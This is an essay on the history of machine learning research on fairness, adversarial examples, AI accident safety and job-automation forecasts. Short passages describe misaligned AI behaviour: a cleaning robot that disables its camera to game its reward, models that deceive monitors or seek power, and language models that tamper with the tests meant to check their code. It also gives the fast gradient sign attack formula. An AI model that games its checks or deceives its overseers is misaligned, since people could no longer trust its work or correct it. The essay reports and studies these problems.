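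Leskovec had worked on software to help judges decide who should wait for trial in jail. He estimated that it could cut crime by about 40% without jailing more people, but he described how such software can go badly wrong. Suppose a judge sees 100 young defendants. Sixty have brought their families and would not commit another crime. Of the 40 who came alone, 20 would. An experienced judge notices the families and releases only the 60, so the court's records show no crimes by released young people. If nobody has recorded which families came, an algorithm that learns from these records will treat all young defendants as safe. It will release all 100, and 20 will commit crimes. The usual tests will not reveal the error, since they use the same records.

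Matthews worried most about the companies that sell such software. At the Legal Aid Society of New York, she had heard about a program for matching DNA samples. Experts who won access to its source code found a routine that did something its makers had sworn it did not do. She asked what would force a company to look for such errors if its customers were satisfied. Langford suggested a law requiring openness. Dwork, who supported openness, warned that people can read a program's code and still not know what the program does.

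The four blamed the data, the software or the companies, and none of them treated public worry as the problem. Matthews wanted computer scientists to "sound the alarm" when their systems were put to uses they were unfit for. No one in the published account mentioned mass unemployment or machines escaping control.

Eight months later, in August 2018, the main data-mining conference held a plenary panel, a session with no competing events. Foster Provost of New York University moderated, and the panellists were Jennifer Neville, Qiang Yang, Jeannette Wing and James Hodson. In the session description, *KDD Plenary Panel* (2018), the first question about what the field should do was how it could "alleviate concerns around AI taking jobs, or taking over". Read literally, this question is about reducing people's fear, which a good public relations campaign could do. It also groups unemployment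 with a machine takeover, although researchers at NIPS in 2015 had nearly agreed about the first and argued about the second. Another question was whether concerns about inequity were "well-founded or rather largely problems of perception".

The rest of the description is less defensive. It includes questions about where the field stands on "the dangers" and how to distribute the value of data fairly. It was also only a prompt, whose assumptions the panellists were free to reject. Still, the question about perception is odd for KDD in 2018. Dwork had given a keynote there a year before, "What's Fair?". In her abstract, printed in ACM's *KDD 2017 Showcases the Latest in Data Science and Machine Learning* (2017), she takes it as fact that algorithms have values built into them and treats the study of unfairness as new mathematics. Provost himself had spoken about a method for explaining the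 decisions of complicated models at the first workshop on fairness in machine learning.

### How fairness got its own conference

Two annual workshop series ran during this period, one on fairness and the other on safety, understood first as reliability.

| Year | Fairness | Safety and reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | FAT/ML at NIPS | |
| 2015 | FAT/ML at ICML | |
| 2016 | FAT/ML in New York | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at ICML and NIPS |
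| 2017 | FAT/ML at KDD; tutorial at NIPS | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at ICML |
| 2018 | First FAT* conference; FAT/ML at ICML | |
| 2019 | Second FAT* conference | SafeAI at AAAI; SafeML at ICLR; AISafety at IJCAI; tutorial at ICML |
| 2022 | Fifth conference, now called FAccT | ML Safety at NeurIPS |

At the data mining conference KDD in 2014, Kayla Jacobs of the Technion and Robert Munro of the company Idibon ran a four-hour Data Ethics workshop with 25 listed participants. Much of it was about privacy, but Solon Barocas of Princeton spoke about discrimination. That December, Barocas and Moritz Hardt held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at NIPS.

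Barocas and Hardt's NeurIPS abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, also began from public worry. It mentions "growing anxieties" about automated decisions in policing, healthcare and employment. It also cites a White House report that had asked technical experts to help stop discrimination, which Barocas and Hardt promise to do. The questions they then list are about the technology, including how to remove discriminatory bias while keeping predictions accurate and how to test whether an existing system complies with a policy. They treated the public's anxieties as a reason to change the systems, whereas one of the questions for the KDD panel was how to calm such anxieties.

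Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who was writing a book on harmful algorithms, described the event in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (mathbabe, 2014). Michael Tschantz presented an experiment in which he and Anupam Datta had set up new browsers to pose as otherwise identical men and women. Google showed the "men" far more advertisements related to jobs paying over $200,000. These were mostly for career coaching, so it was unclear whether Google or the advertisers were responsible. Participants also wondered how much the result meant, since Google changes its software all the time and the same experiment might give a different result an hour later.

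O'Neil wrote that when she left her job in 2011 to study such questions, they were, as far as she knew, on nobody else's radar. But data miners had been publishing on discrimination since 2008. FAT/ML soon brought the two groups together. The 2015 schedule in ICML's listing includes Sara Hajian on discrimination-aware data mining and Salvatore Ruggieri, a co-author of the 2008 KDD paper. In 2016 the workshop met in New York next to CITP's *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*|

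## Technical papers on fairness, robustness and accidents

To get a paper into the main programme of these conferences, researchers have to define a problem precisely and give reviewers a way to compare solutions. Between 2008 and 2021, computer scientists did this for discrimination, for models that fail on unusual or hostile inputs, and for accidents, meaning damage that a system's designers did not intend. Each time, they had to leave something out to make the problem precise, and other researchers then argued about whether they had omitted the important part.

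### Fairness before COMPAS

Data miners started first, partly because the law had already defined the problem. In civil rights law, discrimination means treating people unfairly or unequally because they belong to a particular group. In *Discrimination aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) looked for it in the rules that a program extracts from past decisions, such as a rule that a bank refuses applicants who have few savings and live in a certain district. They showed that deleting race and sex from the records is not enough to prevent discrimination when someone can combine the remaining rules with other knowledge.

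Suppose a bank has refused 60 of 100 applicants from one postcode, and its records do not include race. If other sources show that 90 of the 100 belong to a minority, at most 10 of those refused do not. The bank must therefore have refused at least 50 of the 90, or 56%, by a rule that mentions only a postcode. American lenders used to do this deliberately by marking off neighbourhoods where they would not lend, a practice called redlining. Pedreschi and colleagues gave a formal account of redlining and tested their method on a set of German credit records. The set has only 1,000 records, but many later papers on discrimination also used it, according to *Discrimination Discovery*, lecture slides from MPI-SWS.

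Three years later, a group that included lawyers and privacy researchers proposed a joint research plan in *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues, 2011). By August 2016, when Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo taught the tutorial *Algorithmic Bias* at KDD, data miners had moved on from finding discrimination in old records to designing methods that would not repeat it.

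Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, came to it from web advertising. A newspaper had reported that a tracking network sorted visitors to a website into 66 groups, which the bank Capital One used to decide which credit cards to show them. Dwork and colleagues proposed that a fair system treats similar people similarly, and turned this into a condition that a computer can check. First, someone assigns every pair of people a distance *d* between 0 (the same for this purpose) and 1 (completely different). The system then gives each person a probability of each outcome, and the probabilities for two people may differ by no more than the distance between them:

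*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities for person *x*, and *D* measures how far apart two such sets are. If two visitors are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of seeing the better card, the other must have at least a 60% chance. Within these limits, the company can choose whatever rule earns it the most. Finding that rule means solving a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently.

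Dwork and colleagues also explained why accepting the same proportion of each group, a condition called statistical parity, is not enough. A bank could lend to 10% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants, but pick the Black applicants least likely to repay and later use their defaults as a reason to stop lending to Black applicants. Their own condition rules this out if the distances between applicants correctly reflect how similar they are. They expected a regulator to impose the distances or a civil rights organisation to propose them, and admitted that justifying the distances was among the most challenging aspects of their approach.

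### The COMPAS dispute and the fairness identity

ProPublica's report on court software, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, gave researchers a real system and, just as usefully, its data. The software was COMPAS, from the company Northpointe. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters used a public records request to get two years of scores from Broward County, Florida. They matched these to court records by name and date of birth, and checked who had been arrested again within two years. COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted every score of 5 or more as higher risk. For 7,214 defendants they could compare the rating with what happened; the results for the two largest groups were:

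| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these rates did not account for the different base rates. It preferred to compare defendants with the same rating, because those rated higher-risk were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Both sides had calculated correctly from the same data.

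Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this was possible. The first version of the paper came out in October 2016, only five months after ProPublica's report. It contains an identity, an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate and *p* is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool flags, which equals 1 minus the false negative rate.

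An example with numbers shows why this holds. Suppose a tool has a PPV and a TPR of 0.8 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people will reoffend and the tool flags 400 of them. These 400 must be 80% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 100 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group the base rate is 20%, so the tool flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and 40 of the 800 other people, a false positive rate of 5%. The tool is equally good in both groups by two reasonable standards, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

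Different base rates account for most of the gap between COMPAS's false positive rates, which were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. According to the identity, if the software had had the same PPV (63%) and TPR (72%) for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have risen only to 27%.

The identity means that when base rates differ, no imperfect tool can give two groups the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate. Chouldechova noted that two other teams had reached closely related results at about the same time. Someone still has to decide who should bear the errors. Keeping the PPV equal and bringing the Black false positive rate down to the white one would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ, for example by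 using a different cut-off score for each group. A judge or legislator might well refuse to hold people of different races to different cut-offs. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and left this decision to them.

The identity also takes the base rates as given, though they come from arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solve only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so many people counted as not reoffending may have reoffended without getting caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the base rates partly reflect that difference in policing. The identity also does not imply that courts should stop using such tools. Chouldechova wanted to keep them because in many studies they predict better than professionals do. The harm of a false positive depends on how the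 score is used. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, in which case a false positive brings a benefit instead of a longer wait in jail.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the software came from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, and the project began as Joy Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT after she had trouble with face detection systems. Existing test sets were unlikely to reveal a problem with dark skin, since 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled a new set, balanced by gender and by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned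 men.

"Gender Shades" required no access to the companies' code, only photographs and the products' outputs. There was also no dispute about how to define fairness, because a company can improve its results for dark-skinned women without making them worse for anyone else. Engineers could therefore act on these findings much more easily than on those about COMPAS. But better accuracy does not settle whether police, for example, should use face analysis at all.

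Fairness has since become partly a legal requirement. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists credit scoring and some tools for estimating a person's risk of reoffending as high-risk uses, for which its requirements include checking the data for bias. The Act does not specify which of the competing definitions of fairness to use, so the people who build and inspect these systems still have to choose.

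### Adversarial examples

Research on robustness grew quickly after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a neural network misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they asked how a network could do so well on new pictures and still fail on near copies of them. They guessed that such "adversarial examples" are extremely rare among all possible pictures but lie close to almost every ordinary one, much as fractions lie arbitrarily close to any number.

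*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a more ordinary explanation of these errors. Much of a network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. Suppose a picture has 150,000 values, the weights have an average size of 0.01, and an attacker can change each value by 0.007. Changing one value moves the total by about 0.00007, which is negligible. But if the attacker chooses the direction of each change so that they all push the total the same way, it moves by 10.5, which can easily be enough to change the answer. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

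To find the right direction for each value, they used the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the original picture, *y* its correct label and θ the network's weights. *J* is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* measures how a small increase in each pixel value changes the loss, and the attack uses only its sign, plus or minus. Every pixel value then moves by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. Engineers already use gradients to adjust a network's weights and lower the loss during training, and the attack applies the same calculation to the picture to raise it.

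In the best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. A photograph of a panda looked unchanged, but the network GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. The picture became the standard illustration of the subject, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, reprints it. On handwritten digits, with larger changes that still left the digits easy for people to read, one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

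The natural defence is to train on the attacks. At every step of training, Goodfellow and colleagues made new adversarial examples and gave them the same weight as the ordinary ones. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the network also did slightly better on normal digits. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86% or more. But when the improved network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The researchers had also tested it against the same kind of attack they used in training.

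Researchers kept proposing better defences, and others kept breaking them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted 18 defences that turned out to be weaker than their inventors had reported. Their more basic complaint concerned the attacker assumed in well over fifty papers, who receives a random picture and may alter it only by a tiny amount. Many of these papers cited security as their motive, but Gilmer and colleagues looked for real systems with such an attacker and "were unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability".

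Real attackers have much more freedom. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the video or film it off a television, because viewers will put up with a worse picture. Spammers design their images from scratch. The most common example in the papers was an attacker who makes subtle changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since some blow down in the wind. The usual measure of a small change also doesn't match what people notice, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but counts as a large change.

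Ian Goodfellow was himself one of the critics. The objection applies to papers that promised security, but not to his and his colleagues' original reason for interest, which was that networks with excellent test scores were "not learning the true underlying concepts". Making a tiny change to an input is a good test of that. The criticism also limits how well the papers show what researchers feared. Dozens of authors named a danger in the first paragraph, where they usually explain why their work is important, and hardly discussed it again. The papers are much better evidence that researchers had found an interesting problem with a clear way to score results.

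In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues found that most work still concentrated on small changes to inputs, and they asked for research on attacks that people can see or that defenders have not anticipated. Researchers still use the gradient sign method as a test. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), for example, applies it to image datasets. Much of the newer work is on prompts that get around the safeguards of language models. These attackers can write whatever they like, so they are much less constrained than an attacker who can make only small changes to an image.

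### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to do for the fear of misaligned objectives what others had done for discrimination. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as a case in which designers had some task in mind and the system they built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

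- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking.** The designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it cannot ask the owner about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out new ways of mopping, but never a wet mop in an electrical socket.
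- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking occur because the designers wrote down the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the designers could recognise a good result but checking is too expensive to do often enough. Unsafe exploration and errors under distributional shift can occur even with a correct objective, because the robot has learned from too little experience or the wrong kind.

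The vase problem is hard to solve. The designers could subtract points for breaking vases, but they would also need penalties for damaging sockets, walls and everything else in the room. They could penalise any change from the starting state, but then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing things. They could compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising "empowerment", a measure of how precisely a robot's actions control what happens next. By this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for very little, since it can only be pressed or not pressed. The penalty might also lead a robot to smash the vase early to remove its power to smash it later.

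The vase is a small version of Russell's argument about variables that an objective leaves out. Amodei and colleagues knew this literature well and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and one of them, Paul Christiano, had support from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants. But they thought a discussion of accidents did not need extreme scenarios, which could make it speculative and imprecise. They placed Bostrom's institute and MIRI in a separate "futurist community" that had not worked much on modern machine learning. They also observed that the public often used "AI safety" to mean accident risk, and in their title they adopted the term for the kind of research their colleagues did.

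People who fear extinction could object that the paper omits the important half of the argument, the machine's reason to resist correction. In the cleaning robot example, the owner can unplug the robot, buy a new vase and change the objective. Amodei and colleagues mention shutdown only briefly, as one application of a method for limiting side effects, and call it "an interesting problem in its own right". Yann LeCun could have accepted their whole list of problems without retracting anything he said about off switches.

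"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argued that work on practical problems would probably help with "a broad variety of potential risks, both short- and long-term". This has some merit, because disabling an off switch is itself a side effect, so a robot that reliably left its surroundings alone would also leave the switch alone. The researchers also expected systems to become more autonomous and people to have fewer chances to correct them. But their argument assumes that a method that works on a simple robot will also work on a machine that can foresee how people will test it, and nobody in 2016 had a system on which to check that.

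Other critics thought the list was too far removed from real systems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of the five problems with cases from actual use and looked for difficulties that the original definitions had missed.

### Unsolved Problems in ML Safety

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues published "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", five years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a cleaning robot to illustrate its research agenda. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of its four authors, had also worked on the earlier paper. The new agenda has four parts: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers cyberattacks and bad decisions by institutions. Its examples include the 2010 Flash Crash, in which trading programs briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value, and the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes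 killed 346 people.

Hendrycks and colleagues discussed long-term dangers much more openly in their 2021 agenda. They defined the field as having an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", and listed self-preservation and power-seeking among the unintended goals that researchers should learn to detect. They warned that a capable model might deceive its monitors simply because this earned it more human approval, and compared such a model to the cars Volkswagen designed to cheat emissions tests.

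By then they could also point to real systems. GPT-3 had shown a hidden ability by learning arithmetic that nobody had set out to teach it. In a boat racing game, a program had learned to drive the wrong way, catch fire and hit other boats, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Hendrycks and colleagues connected such cases with adversarial examples like the panda. If engineers train one network to judge another's behaviour, the second network is rewarded for finding inputs that fool the judge, so the judge has to withstand them.

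Both agendas strongly supported fairness research but left it to others. Leaving it out was a choice, because face-analysis software that fails on dark-skinned faces after training on mostly light-skinned ones fits the 2016 definition of distributional shift very well.

### Data, measures and systems in use

The three lines of research started with very different materials:

| | Fairness | Robustness | Accidents (2016) |
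|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Credit records, court records, photographs of faces | Standard image collections | No shared data for side effects or reward hacking |
| Measure | Differences in error or acceptance rates between groups | Error rate when an attacker may change each input by up to ε | No agreed measure of a side effect |
| Baseline | A company's product, or the same model without a fairness condition | An undefended network, then earlier defences | Little earlier work on wrong objectives |
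| System in use | COMPAS and three companies' face software | Mostly imagined attacks on road signs | An imaginary cleaning robot |

Fairness research was the most closely tied to real-world problems, but it relied heavily on a few datasets. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified an important mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year recidivism data, which a growing number of studies were by then using to test definitions of fairness. Robustness was the easiest to measure. A student could download the images, run an attack defined in one line of mathematics and compare the result with the previous year's, but the result did not show whether a real attacker would use that method.

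Within the accident agenda, distributional shift already had a large literature, and Amodei and colleagues could suggest a specific experiment, such as training a speech recogniser to detect when a recording is too noisy for it to transcribe reliably. Side effects and reward hacking, the problems closest to Russell's argument, had much less prior research. A young researcher who wanted to work on safety and also publish therefore had a good reason to choose distributional shift, the problem that had least to do with losing control of AI.

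Now that the systems exist, developers regularly find reward hacking in the language models they train. For example, some models tamper with the tests meant to check their code. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the field, cites both agendas alongside studies of safety in aviation and hospitals.

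## Forecasts of job loss

Job loss was the danger that leading researchers were most willing to acknowledge in public. Speakers at NIPS in 2015 came closer to agreeing about it than about any other topic, and the description of the 2018 KDD panel also mentioned it. After New York University and the White House held a series of panels on AI, the NYU Center for Data Science called the idea of an AI takeover "overblown" but the fear of AI replacing parts of the workforce "a valid concern". The panellists mainly proposed education, including help for adults whose jobs disappear. Governments and colleges would have to provide that, which left computer scientists with little to build, and few of them did research on job loss.

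### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Much of the public argument was about the best-known forecast, Frey and Osborne's (2013) estimate in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. Osborne was a machine learning researcher at Oxford who later co-organised the NIPS symposium. He and Frey thanked three people better known for thinking about superintelligence, Nick Bostrom, Murray Shanahan and Daniel Dewey, for their suggestions.

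They began with O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they read the entries for 70 occupations and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the work, given enough data. They labelled an occupation 1 if the equipment could do all of its tasks, and 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

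Next they described every occupation by nine O*NET ratings, which stood for three obstacles that they expected to hold machines back for at least a decade or two:

| Obstacle | O*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

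For manual dexterity, a low rating corresponds to screwing in a light bulb, a medium rating to packing oranges quickly, and a high rating to performing open-heart surgery.

They then trained a Gaussian process classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples and gives probabilities for new ones. It estimates a hidden score *f* for each occupation, on the assumption that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores, and converts the score into a probability:

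P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 becomes a probability of 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. If an occupation is unlike any of the 70, its score stays close to 0 and its probability close to 50%.

To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations and compared its predictions for the other half with their own labels. They repeated this 100 times. On average, the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen occupation labelled "1" above a randomly chosen one labelled "0" was 0.894. Guessing would give 0.5, and a simpler linear model scored 0.827.

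Finally, they applied the classifier to 702 occupations, which employed about 138 million people, and counted workers as at high risk if their occupation's probability of automation was 70% or more. That was 47% of the total, or about 65 million people, including most workers in transport, office support and factory production. Another 19% were at medium risk and 33% at low risk. Lower-paid occupations tended to have higher probabilities.

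Frey and Osborne's classifier sometimes contradicted the labels it was trained on. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they had labelled restaurant servers as safe, but the model gave the occupation a 94% chance of automation. Frey and Osborne regarded such changes as corrections of likely labelling mistakes, although they had chosen these occupations because they were so sure of the labels.

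### What the 47% means

Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They gave no date beyond "perhaps a decade or two". They considered what machines could do, but not whether a machine would be cheaper than a worker or whether the law would allow it. They looked only at jobs that existed in 2010. Their forecast would be right if all 65 million jobs disappeared and 70 million new ones replaced them, or if employers kept everyone because people were cheaper.

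The score of 0.894 measures only how well the model reproduces the opinions of the people who labelled the data. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody can know whether an occupation is automatable until someone has automated it. If the labellers all overestimated what computers could do in the same way, the model would reproduce their mistake and score just as well.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with changes in US employment from 2019 to 2024 for a different set of 70 occupations. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the medium-risk ones, and rose by 8% in the low-risk ones. Employment of telemarketers, to whom Frey and Osborne had given a probability of 99%, fell by half. But the number of people working as models, at 98%, rose by 131%, and without them the average fall in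 the high-risk group would have been about 6%. The averages weight all occupations equally, regardless of size, and the period includes the pandemic. The results give some support to Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations, but none to the idea that half of all jobs will soon disappear.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The main objection came from economists, who pointed out that machines usually take over particular tasks, while most jobs consist of several. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used an international survey that asked workers what they did at work. For the US workers, they estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation depended on these tasks and on other characteristics such as education. They then calculated a separate probability for each worker. Only 9% of US workers had a probability of 70% or more. The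 average share across 21 OECD countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks, for example, a 98% probability of automation, so every clerk counts towards the 47% of US jobs they considered at high risk. But Arntz and colleagues found that only 24% of these clerks could do their job without group work or face-to-face contact, which are often hard to automate. The share was only 4% among retail salespeople, whose probability Frey and Osborne put at 92%.

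The 9% figure also has problems. Arntz and colleagues fitted their model to Frey and Osborne's probabilities instead of collecting new judgments about what machines could do. Such a model usually gives less extreme values than the data behind it, so some workers would probably have dropped below the 70% threshold even if the original probabilities were right. An employer can also cut jobs without automating any of them completely. If software does half the work of 100 clerks, the employer may keep 50, all of whom still talk to their colleagues. The objection is strong against the idea that half of all occupations could vanish, but it does not set an upper limit on job losses. Arntz and colleagues warned against reading their figure as a forecast of losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks and new technology also creates jobs.

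Another machine learning researcher who worked on the subject was Tom Mitchell, who according to Carnegie Mellon University founded the world's first machine learning department. With the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, he tried to describe which tasks suited the methods of the time. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, gave eight criteria, a short version of a 21-item list:

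- The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs.
- Large digital datasets of examples exist, or someone can create them.
- There is clear feedback, with goals that people can define and measure.
- The task needs no long chains of reasoning based on common sense or wide background knowledge.
- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision.
- Some errors are acceptable.
- The task does not change quickly.
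- It requires no special dexterity or mobility.

By these criteria, a lawyer could use machine learning to find the relevant documents for a case, but would have a much harder time using it to interview witnesses or plan a winning strategy.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell were less confident than Frey and Osborne that social and creative work was safe from automation. A company could train a sales chatbot on records of which answers had led to a sale. Software had already designed a heat exchanger that met its requirements better than any human design, because a simulator could evaluate each attempt. They were right that creative work might be automated, but their criterion about long chains of reasoning is also outdated. Broady and colleagues cite Spotify's announcement that most of its developers no longer need to write code and only review what AI has written.

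Even a perfect list of suitable tasks would not be enough to predict how many jobs will be lost. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell listed six economic factors that also matter, including how much more people buy when prices fall. Suppose software lets each bookkeeper handle twice as many accounts, and bookkeeping becomes cheaper. Firms will need more bookkeepers if customers then want three times as much bookkeeping, but a quarter fewer if customers want only 50% more.

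Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, paid online workers to rate 2,069 work activities against a list of criteria for suitability for machine learning, and used the ratings to score 964 occupations. Most occupations had some suitable tasks, and few if any had only suitable ones. The scores were almost uncorrelated with wages, whereas Frey and Osborne had expected automation to hit low-paid workers hardest. Undertakers ranked among the five most suitable occupations, which is a reason not to take the ranking too literally.

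### Walsh's survey of experts and the public

In early 2017 Toby Walsh, who had helped launch the open letter on autonomous weapons, asked a larger group of researchers, as well as non-experts, which of the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne's group had labelled by hand were at risk of automation in the next two decades. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) covers three groups. The AI experts had published at the conferences AAAI or IJCAI. The robotics experts had published at a leading robotics conference or were fellows of a professional society. The non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a news website. Walsh also asked when there would be a 50% chance that a computer could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

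| Group | Number of people | Occupations at risk, out of 70 (mean) | Year for a 50% chance (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 2065 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 2061 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 2039 |

Frey and Osborne's group had labelled 37 of the 70 occupations as automatable. Walsh emphasised that the experts were more cautious, and he wanted to lower public expectations, partly because AI research had lost funding in the past when it disappointed people. The AI experts still thought that 44% of the occupations were at risk within 20 years. People who published at mainstream conferences evidently took the danger of job loss seriously, even though hardly any of them worked on it.

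The comparison with the public is less reliable. The readers had found the survey through an article about a computer beating top poker players, which also discussed Frey and Osborne's study. This may help explain why the readers' median answer was also 37. Walsh asked about the next two decades, while the original labellers had considered existing equipment. Because Frey and Osborne chose the 70 occupations for being easy to label, the 44% cannot be converted into a share of all jobs.

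### Employment in 2026

By late 2026, job losses on the scale that many people had inferred from the 47% figure had not appeared. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, mainly because companies were hiring fewer of them. The paper does not claim that AI caused the whole gap, some of which seems to have begun before generative AI. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) similarly found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, because people were taking longer to find jobs and not because they were leaving or losing them at a higher rate. However,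 *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) called the effects on the labour market so far "small and somewhat mixed". The earlier forecasts estimated what machines could do without considering whom employers would stop hiring, so they could not have predicted a gap between younger and older workers in the same occupation.

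### Why the subject passed to economists

Frey and Osborne trained a standard classifier on labels that were opinions, and the outcomes it predicted lay in the future. A reviewer at a machine learning conference would probably have asked which of its predictions anyone could check. Machine learning researchers could have measured something narrower by comparing a system's accuracy and cost with those of paid workers on a sample of real office tasks, such as sorting documents for a court case. Or they could have trained a model on the occupations of 1990 and tested whether it predicted which ones had shrunk by 2010. Frey and Osborne wrote that historical data could not help them, because most industries had not yet adopted the technologies they were describing.

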